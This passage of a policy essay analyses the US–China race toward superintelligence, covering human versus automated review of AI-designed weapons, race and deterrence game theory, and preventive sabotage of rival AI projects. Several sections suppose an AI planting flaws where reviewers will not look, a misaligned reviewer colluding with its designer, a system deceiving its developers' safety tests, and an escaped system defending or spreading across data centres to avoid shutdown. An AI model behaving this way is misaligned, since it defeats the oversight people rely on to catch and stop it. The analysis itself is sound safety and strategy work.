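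The department is more cautious about software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since September 8 treats code written by AI as unverified input. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to functions critical to safety or security.

### Two timetables for one program

Suppose a state's superintelligence proposes a new kind of attack drone, and a rival needs 18 months (an invented figure) to deploy a countermeasure once it sees production begin. The state can check the system's work at every stage or hardly at all.

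| Stage | Little human review | Full human review |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 month | 4 months |
| Testing | 1 month | 6 months |
| Contracts and approval | 1 month | 12 months |
| Production | 6 months | 12 months |
| Training and deployment | 1 month | 6 months |
| Total | 10 months | 40 months |

With little review, production begins after month 3, so the rival has its countermeasure by month 21. The drones are ready by month 10, which gives the state 11 months in which the rival has no countermeasure. With full review, production begins after month 22, and the rival has its countermeasure by month 40, when the drones are also ready. The state then has no advantage, even though the design and the system behind it are the same.

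The faster program needs a more trustworthy system. Suppose the system makes 10,000 safety-critical choices in designing the drone and its software, five of them are dangerous, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the dangerous choices they examine. If they examine every choice, one dangerous choice gets through on average. If they have time to examine only 5 percent of the choices, 4.8 dangerous ones get through on average. To be as safe as the slow program, the fast one would need a system that made dangerous choices only about a fifth as often. The difference could be even larger if the system planted the flaws deliberately, since it could put them where reviewers were least likely to look.

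The state can save some time without reducing review. Suppose that nine of the 12 months for contracts and approval are spent waiting for money and signatures, and that extra production lines would halve the time in the factory. If the state eliminates that wait and adds the lines, the fully reviewed program takes 25 months. Production begins after month 13, the rival is ready by month 31, and the state has a six-month advantage. That is a little more than half the advantage it could get with hardly any review, and the state relies on the system no more than before.

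Better contracting, spare factories and well-trained troops could therefore considerably increase a state's advantage. But rivals can make the same improvements. Once the waiting is gone, most of the remaining months go to designing, testing, building and training, which is also when people find out whether the drone works as the system predicted. Each countermeasure also requires a new version, which people then have to check. The January memo calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", but a state could keep doing that only if it trusted the updates.

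In combat, a state can keep up its reviews for a while by adding people. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command claimed more than 1,000 AI-assisted strikes in Iran in the first 24 hours of a 2026 operation. If reviewing a target takes 20 minutes, 14 teams working around the clock could review 1,000 a day. At 100 times that pace, the military would need about 1,400 teams. A six-month lead in drones, with people still approving the targets, might win a regional war, but it would fall far short of dominance over every other great power.

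### Whether automation could supply the review

A defender of the dominance claim can reply that AI could do the checking too. If an automated reviewer examined all 10,000 choices in a few days and caught 80 percent of the dangerous ones, the fast program would be as safe as the slow one and keep its 11-month advantage. The June memorandum that Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* aims at something similar. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, says it treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off".

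The reply is strongest where results are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof, and weaker where the reviewer has to judge a design that people can't follow. A reviewer that was a copy of the designer might share its blind spots or, if the designer was misaligned, its aims. It might then let all five dangerous choices through while officials believed the drone had passed.

The state could use a separate, simpler model as the reviewer, which might be easier to trust because it would only review designs and would not run factories. But a simpler model might fail to understand what a superintelligence had designed. Automation can therefore provide both speed and review only if the state already has an automated reviewer it can trust.

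The White House memorandum more or less accepts this. It requires military AI to be steerable, meaning that people can shape how it works internally so that it pursues the goals they set. Steerability in this sense is close to intent alignment. The memorandum also gives defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verification.

Nguyen warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and those means are still limited. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would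 continuously monitor the system after deployment. As of February, the Pentagon had filled three of the ten positions it had authorized for the group that helps teach those tenets.

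## Whether a lead buys time for alignment or uses it up

An automated reviewer that officials could trust would take time to build, as would most other ways of making a superintelligence obey. Some people who want the United States to be first plan for this. They want it to be far enough ahead of China that it can stop and work on alignment when the danger is greatest, and still win.

On this view, nobody has to solve alignment before the race begins, because the lead will provide time to solve it later. But a state that hurries to get a lead has less time for safety work before it gets there, so the plan could use up more time than the lead provides.

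### A lead to spend

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "cash in" parts of its lead. It might wait six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion for better assurance that its systems are safe, or move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this, but with only two months, he expects fear of China to drive the United States through the explosion without stopping.

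Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, would also use a lead over China to put safety first. Amodei has changed his emphasis. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". By September 2026 he was arguing for developing the most capable systems more slowly. He may see no contradiction, since democracies could slow down more easily if they were ahead.

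Aschenbrenner's plan needs the largest lead, because he wants the United States to use it both to work on alignment and to turn its superintelligence into weapons before China has one too. If the lead is two years and alignment takes 18 months, only six months are left for becoming dominant. Buchanan needs a lead just large enough for the United States to be cautious and still stay first. Pacing the frontier could work with hardly any lead if everyone near the front slowed down together, but a country that slowed down alone might soon be behind.

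The lead may be too small for any of this. The Cipher Brief's estimate of two to three months is close to the lead that Aschenbrenner considers useless for safety. The lead could grow if American companies automated AI research first, but it could also vanish suddenly. Aschenbrenner warns that Chinese spies could steal a finished model, and that China could then race through its own intelligence explosion with fewer precautions.

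Even a large lead helps only if alignment is easy enough to solve before the lead runs out. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that alignment needs three more months of work at the critical stage, a 30 percent chance that it needs a year, and a 20 percent chance that it needs five years. A two-month lead is then never enough, a six-month lead is enough half the time, and a two-year lead is enough 80 percent of the time. If the work isn't finished after a year, a state with a two-year lead knows that it has the five-year problem and one year left. It must then let its rival overtake it or go ahead with a system it can't control. An agreement to slow down would work better for a problem that hard, because it could last longer than any one country's lead.

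The people in front also have to be willing to stop, and if a lead of mere months could be decisive, waiting six months would be an enormous risk. The evidence so far on what developers do when safety competes with speed is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 and reportedly broke a promise to give the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their most capable systems. That is encouraging, but a developer gives up much less by pausing in a commercial race than Aschenbrenner thinks it would by pausing during an intelligence explosion.

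### How much safety a lead can buy

How careful the leader can be depends on what the runner-up will do to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study this with a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI:

- There are n teams. Each has a random capability, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
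- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is its enmity, which runs from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

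The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so a team can easily overtake the others by being slightly less careful.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

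Suppose that every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra victory replaces a rival's victory, worth s(1 − e), with its own, worth s, so the improvement is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

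s = μ / (ne)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Below this level a team does better by being more careful, and above it by being less careful.

With a capability range of 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent in the first and 80 percent in the second. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and a team in a crowded race probably won't win.

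The formula changes when every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), so it tries to overtake only if s is greater than Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

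This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead can leave room for safety, but how much room depends on enmity. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would often rather let the leader win than risk a disaster. Halving enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", which suggests an enmity close to 1. The worse he considers a Chinese victory, the less safety an American lead allows, at least if China feels the same way about losing.

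At maximum enmity, the leader also uses up its whole lead on precautions, leaving its score no higher than the second team's would be with none. This does no harm in the model, because a win by any margin is a complete victory. But a state that needed a year's head start to become dominant would have to keep that year in reserve and accept less safety.

In a middle case, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with a capability range of 1.

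| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk of disaster is lowest when neither side knows how capable either of them is. If two bitter rivals find out how capable they both are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because they will often find that they are close in capability. Openness might therefore not calm the race, since inspectors who reported each side's progress might make both sides less careful, unless the two had also agreed to stop. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreements, harder to achieve.

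The model optimistically assumes that a team can always achieve complete safety by slowing down enough, but Aschenbrenner says that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. If the best known methods gave only a 60 percent chance of success, no lead could raise the chance above that until someone found better ones. The model also assumes that teams get their leads by luck, whereas a state has to work for one.

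### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Aschenbrenner considers it fanciful to expect both sides to hold back, though that is the obvious alternative if a lead provides so little safety between enemies. He contrasts such restraint with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that secretly broke a treaty could gain dominance over its rival.

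This describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) examines when the race has this form. In its model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added dangers, which include war, misuse and uncontrolled AGI.

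A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other doesn't, but both would still accelerate if they expected the other to, because they would then lose c anyway. Despite the paper's title, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the danger.

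The RAND model also subtracts the harm from loss of control separately, so a country that wins by accelerating receives the full 100 even if its AGI escapes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards and the risks might depend on each other, and this can change the result. Suppose accelerated AGI has a 30 percent chance of escaping control, which leaves both countries with nothing, while baseline AGI stays under control. A country that accelerates alone can now expect 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 20, or 60. It could expect the same 60 if both held back, so the gain of 24 from accelerating has disappeared. Any further loss from accelerating, however small, would then make mutual restraint stable.

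Katzke and Futerman think the dangers are large enough that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, both get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

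The obvious objection is that this result depends on their choice of 10 as the value of mutual restraint. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Someone who expects a controlled superintelligence to bring world domination would probably value racing alone at much more than 2.

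A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes the disagreement more precise. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, D the harm if it escapes, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A state that builds it alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this is positive, meaning q < W/(W + D), and a trust dilemma if it is negative. If D is nine times W, the boundary is a 10 percent chance of losing control.

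The post responds to Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing, who argues that deterrence can't work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons. A state can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but he thinks safety advocates' own view implies that building AGI is the same as firing it. If one side built it secretly and kept control, the other would have no chance to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. Under the post's formula, the chance needs to be that high only if doom is no worse than victory is good. Some leaders might see it that way. One commenter suggests that superintelligence could save the people in charge from dying of old age, so they might value winning very highly.

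The boundary doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of a Chinese victory can't by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent, D is nine times W, and losing the race is as bad as winning is good, the state needs to be at least 44 percent confident. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be about 62 percent confident.

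Much of the disagreement about which game countries are playing is therefore about whether they could control AGI. Taking control for granted means assuming that q, the chance that control fails, is zero, and the race is then always a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner can't assume this, because he admits that control might fail. To show that a treaty would be unstable for the reason he gives, he would have to argue that the chance of failure is small enough to make cheating worthwhile.

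A treaty could also fail in a trust dilemma if neither side could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman borrow the explanation that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. They think superintelligence is a favorable case for arms control, because a project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because companies may approach superintelligence through a series of products, each a little more capable than the last, and the economy would already depend on the earlier ones by the time they got close. Katzke and Futerman also concede that monitoring would be harder if developers learned to train such a system on less hardware or across many sites.

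In a second version of the RAND model, the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives, and mutual restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive soon. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as the careful approach earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 14 more. A state that planned to race now and slow down just before superintelligence would therefore be trying to slow down when the temptation to continue was strongest. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions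 for cooperation.

### What it costs to get ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing damages the safety research that is supposed to make racing safe. They use a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as they build nothing more capable than they can handle safely. This requires tests that show how close they are to that limit, and the ability to stop before they cross it. Much safety research consists of such tests, and the results are of little use to a state that can't risk stopping.

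Speed also leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each system or use it in their work before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves set out a good reply to this. Safety research on weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems may be able to do much of the research. A month with an almost superhuman system could then be worth more than several months with its predecessors. If so, it makes sense to hurry through the early stages and save the time for the end.

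Suppose four generations of AI separate the present from superintelligence, and each takes 12 months at the normal pace or six months in a race. If the United States races and China doesn't, the United States finishes the fourth generation after 24 months and has another 24 months to study it before China catches up. It can still spend 48 months on safety work, the same as without racing, but half of them come at the end, when they may be most valuable. If China races too, both countries finish the fourth generation after 24 months, so neither has a lead and each has lost two years of safety work.

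The plan therefore depends on China not speeding up in response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it would, because an American race would convince Chinese leaders that they had to race to avoid domination. In 2025, they didn't think a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They worry that treating a race as inevitable could start one.

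Slowing China down can give the United States a larger lead without making American developers hurry. Aschenbrenner praises American controls on chip exports and wants laboratories to protect their secrets, and both could have this effect. For someone who wants to use a lead to work on alignment, these measures make much more sense than acceleration. Export controls might still persuade China that it is in a race, but better security at American laboratories seems less likely to.

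Even a well-earned lead wouldn't pay for everything. Besides takeover by misaligned AGI and misuse of aligned AGI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list three ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions gradually weaken societies until they collapse.
- Competition leads people to hand over more and more power to AI systems that individually do as they are told.

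Solving alignment removes only the danger of a misaligned takeover. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, agreements between rivals and time for institutions to adapt, and a more capable AI can't do much to speed up legislation. A government that used its whole lead for technical work could end up with an obedient superintelligence and no agreement to prevent a war over it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their case in a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter. The first table represents the view of people who favor racing: racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not become dominant. A state still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and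 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Restraint becomes attractive only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, mainly to reflect the benefits of cooperation. But people like Aschenbrenner favor racing because they doubt that cooperation is possible, so they are least likely to accept this last change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and add that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. In the forum post's model, racing is the better choice in this situation, but only because the chance of losing control is the same whether one country races or two. Armstrong and colleagues show why a second racer could make both racers more careless.

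Suppose China is certain to race and has a 20 percent chance of losing control if it races alone. Again let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and a loss of control −9. If the United States stays out, it can expect 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−9), or −2.6. If it joins, it has an even chance of winning, so winning and losing cancel out and only the risk of a loss of control affects the expected value. If its entry raises that risk to 40 percent, it can expect −3.6 and would do better to stay out. If the risk rises only to 25 percent, it can expect −2.25 and would do better to race. The break-even point is about 29 percent. The United States would therefore need to know how much its entry would add to the risk, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

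## How a rival reasons when it cannot tell whether control will hold

The state that builds a superintelligence can at least test its own system, but a rival has to judge from outside whether that state will keep control. The rival must then choose whether to wait, negotiate or attack the project. One influential argument is that the rival doesn't need to know whether control will hold, because it would be in mortal danger either way.

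### Danger with or without control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In outline:

1. A state races toward a superintelligence that would give it a strategic monopoly.
2. If the state loses control of the system, its rivals' survival is at risk.
3. If the state keeps control and the system is powerful, their survival is also at risk.
4. The rivals therefore sabotage the project instead of waiting to find out which will happen.
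5. The state foresees the sabotage and doesn't make its bid.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from a covert operation that spoils a training run to a physical attack on data centers.

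Aschenbrenner's argument for dominance fails if the state can't control its superintelligence, but the argument for MAIM applies whether or not it can. Both cases still require a powerful system, though Hendrycks and colleagues mention power only in the case where the state keeps control. An escaped system that can't do much harm doesn't threaten anyone's survival. They also count foreign domination as a threat to survival, although a dominated country might lose only its independence, while a misaligned superintelligence might kill its whole population.

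In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival. The first is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and the third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and the other two about 60 percent each, assuming the earlier claims hold, so the chance of all three is about 25 percent.

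Delaney's first claim doesn't depend on whether the United States can control its AI, because he counts a takeover by a misaligned American system as one way China could be disempowered. He considers that outcome no better for China than American dominance.

### What doubt does to the expected loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that domination by the leader would cost the rival 60 and a catastrophic loss of control would cost it 100. If p is the chance that the leader keeps control, the rival's expected loss from letting the leader finish is

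60p + 100(1 − p)

Suppose a rival would lose 60 units if the leader builds AGI and keeps control of it, and 100 if the leader loses control. If the rival thinks the leader has a 90% chance of keeping control, its expected loss is 54 + 10, or 64. If it thinks the chance is 30%, its expected loss is 18 + 70, or 88. The rival therefore has more reason to attack if it doubts that the leader will keep control.

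Now suppose that failed control would be harmless, perhaps because the operators could shut the system down before it did damage. The expected loss is then 60p, which falls from 54 to 18 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.3. At the lower value, the rival has less reason to attack, because the leader will probably fail to get a usable weapon.

Doubt about control gives a rival more reason to act preventively if it fears an escaped system more than a dominant state, and less reason if it fears an escaped system less. If it fears both equally, the chance that control will hold doesn't affect its motive.

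The rival also has to compare its expected loss with what it would lose by attacking. The table uses four of the attack methods Delaney lists. The figures for what the rival would lose by attacking are invented and include the risk of retaliation, and each attack is assumed to stop the project for good.

| Attack | Cost to the rival | Worth it if a loss of control costs 100 | Worth it if a loss of control costs 0 |
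|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a training run | 10 | Whatever the chance of control | If the chance of control is above 17% |
| Covert sabotage of data centers | 30 | Whatever the chance of control | If the chance of control is above 50% |
| Conventional missile strikes | 70 | If the chance of control is below 75% | Never |
| Nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, to destroy electronics | 95 | If the chance of control is below 12.5% | Never |

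If a loss of control would be catastrophic, the rival should hack the project or sabotage the data centers whatever it believes about control, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. But this holds only for attacks whose harm to the rival itself is less than 60, the smaller of the two losses. The rival would need serious doubts about control before it fired missiles.

Sabotage may only delay the project, in which case its value to the rival depends on how the leader uses the extra time. If the leader spends it on safety work that raises the chance of control from 0.3 to 0.9, the rival's expected loss falls from 88 to 64, though the rival still faces domination. If failed control would be harmless, the same delay raises the rival's expected loss from 18 to 54, so the rival would do better to let the leader rush ahead.

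Delaney points out that China might not attack if it expected to catch up quickly, for instance by stealing American models. But catching up would protect China only from domination, and an escaped American system could still harm it. Even with no risk of domination, China's expected loss would be 10 if the US had a 0.9 chance of keeping control of its system, and 70 if that chance were 0.3. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

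American promises would also reassure China less if it doubted that the United States could control its AI. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its system's specification that it must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to create a new AI without this safeguard. If this lowered China's loss under an American victory from 60 to 20, its expected loss would fall from 64 to 28 with a 0.9 chance of control, but only from 88 to 76 with a 0.3 chance. If China doubted American control, it would also have reason to doubt that the safeguard would work.

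### What a rival must see and damage

To carry out MAIM, a rival has to find the leader's project and recognize how close it is to superintelligence in time to act. It must also be able to reach something the leader can't quickly replace, such as chips, power supplies, key researchers or the training run itself. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice if the intelligence explosion took months to years. A much faster one might catch China unawares, and a much slower one might not give the United States a decisive advantage.

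Control is harder to observe than capability. Satellite images can show a data center, but not whether the system inside it obeys its developer. A spy who stole the developer's safety test results would learn what the developer believed, but would also be misled if the system had deceived the developer.

This uncertainty matters little for sabotage that would do the rival itself little harm, which is worthwhile at any chance of control if a loss of control would be catastrophic. It matters a great deal for missile strikes. Suppose attacking would bring the rival a loss of 70, and it thinks the leader's chance of keeping control is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Its expected loss from waiting is 76, so it would attack. If it learned that the chance was 0.9, its expected loss from waiting would be 64, and it would wait.

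A leader with good control therefore has a reason to prove it. But a leader with poor control would want to give the same impression. Proof that a system obeys also shows that the state can use it as a weapon, so it would reassure a rival that mainly feared an escaped system but alarm one that expected failed control to be harmless.

Some kinds of sabotage could make control less likely to hold. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so. If the United States then stopped trusting its models for military work, it would be less likely to become dominant. But if it used them anyway, and the tampering had lowered the chance of control from 0.9 to 0.3, China would have raised its own expected loss from 64 to 88. A rival that feared an escaped system would do better to attack the hardware or falsely claim to have planted code.

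The rival must also decide when to act, and Delaney sees no clear red line. The United States could keep enlarging its computing clusters and training runs in steps each too small to provoke China. He suggests that ambiguity can still deter, as it does when NATO leaves open exactly which Russian incursions would lead it to shoot down an aircraft. A rival could also begin with minor cyberattacks to show the leader what it will not tolerate.

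### What RAND's analysts assume about control

Three RAND analysts quickly criticized MAIM in a commentary published on March 13, 2025. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, evaluate the proposal and its likely effects on policy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recounts their main objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.
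- Intelligence about a rival's AI would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.
- A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack.
- Each side would watch the other so anxiously that it could easily misread what it saw, which might produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The objection that superintelligence would protect its state from attack assumes that the state still controls the system and can order it to stop a rival's missiles. An escaped system might also stop the missiles, to protect the computers it ran on, so a rival that waited too long might be unable to attack whether or not the state kept control. This gives the rival a reason to strike early, on poor evidence, which worsens the instability that concerns the RAND analysts.

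Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence, avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to damage.

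Mazarr expects loss-of-control incidents, some of them serious threats to the American homeland, and he includes work on alignment and control in his plans for resilience. But he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, so he treats these incidents as separate dangers that a country can withstand. He thinks both losses in the example are smaller. If the rival would lose 10 from domination and 30 from a loss of control, its expected loss would be 12 at a 0.9 chance of control and 24 at a 0.3 chance. The lower chance of control would still double the expected loss, but neither loss would be large enough to justify a missile strike. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change his assessment. A very fast intelligence explosion might create one, and it would also be the hardest kind to control.

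In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025), also at RAND, study when the race might lead to war. They examine AGI from a political rather than a technical perspective, asking how continued rapid progress would affect international stability. They analyze three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

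*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, identifies the four variables that matter most (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*): the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive strategies would work, how much a state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first.

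A state could hardly enjoy those advantages without controlling its AGI. Burdette and Demelash describe the danger of a hostile state that grows stronger and then makes excessive demands, but a state can't use an escaped system to make demands. If losing control only left the balance of power unchanged, doubt about control would make an attack less likely, as in the example where failure is harmless. For doubt to make an attack more likely, the argument would have to include the harm that an escaped system could do to other countries.

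The argument about monopolies also depends on control. A state that couldn't control its AGI would have no useful monopoly to preserve. A state that had controlled its AGI only with difficulty might expect a hurried follower to fail to control its own. If it thought such a failure would be catastrophic for everyone, it would have another reason to attack.

Clark thinks the paper poses an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack. Explaining that AI may also be uncontrollable could make a rival even more willing, although it would give the leading state a reason to slow down. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI in general might increase the pressure for preventive action, or it might discourage leaders from taking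 great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. They want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. They don't aim to win the AGI race or slow it down.

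The strategy doesn't require the dominance claim to be correct, because Frelinger and Mueller describe an overwhelming first-mover advantage as an expectation that drives the race. But the military threats they want to counter come from adversaries, who would need enough control over their AI to use it in their armed forces. Better defenses against those forces would make a rival's dominance less harmful to the United States, just as American promises would make American dominance less harmful to China. The defenses would help less if the greater danger were a rival's system escaping control, though some, such as protection against cyberattacks, might also help with that.

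Resilient data centers could also make an escaped system harder to stop. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that an attacker can't halt AGI development by destroying a few of them. This makes an attack less tempting. But if a misaligned system spread across those data centers, its own government might also struggle to shut it down, and a rival would have lost a way to intervene.

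### When both sides doubt control

MAIM is meant to make the leader hold back without a war. Delaney thinks the United States might hold back because it would prefer a negotiated settlement to a nuclear war, but how much it gave up would depend on how confident it was that control would hold. He also suggests it could avoid appearing to submit by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. A government that really had such concerns would find this easier.

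Delaney compares outcomes by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by the value of the resulting future. Suppose the chance is 0.8 if the United States and China both slow down and 0.5 if the United States races. Leaving aside the risk of war, slowing down is better for the United States if a future it shares with China is worth more than 62.5 percent as much as one it dominates. If alignment were certain in both cases, slowing down would be better only if the shared future were worth more than the dominated one.

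Delaney expects that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. This seems more likely if China feared an escaped system than if it feared only American dominance, because a China worried only about dominance might prefer to slow the United States down and use the time to catch up. A Chinese offer to stop together would therefore be some evidence that China feared an escaped system.

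Shared danger also matters in Root's models. Without accumulating risks, the United States and China sabotage each other even though both would grow most by cooperating, and the possibility of preemptive strikes worsens the outcome. Adding those risks could make cooperation possible.

But the two sides might disagree about the chance of control. Suppose the leader values a controlled superintelligence at 100 and an uncontrolled one at −100. If both sides put the chance of control at 0.3, the leader expects −40 from finishing the project and has its own reason to stop. If the leader instead puts the chance at 0.9, it expects to gain 80 and sees no reason to stop unless the rival threatens a missile strike. The rival, still at 0.3, expects to lose 88, which is enough to justify a strike in the earlier example.

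## Controllability as a condition of AI power in Chinese official thinking

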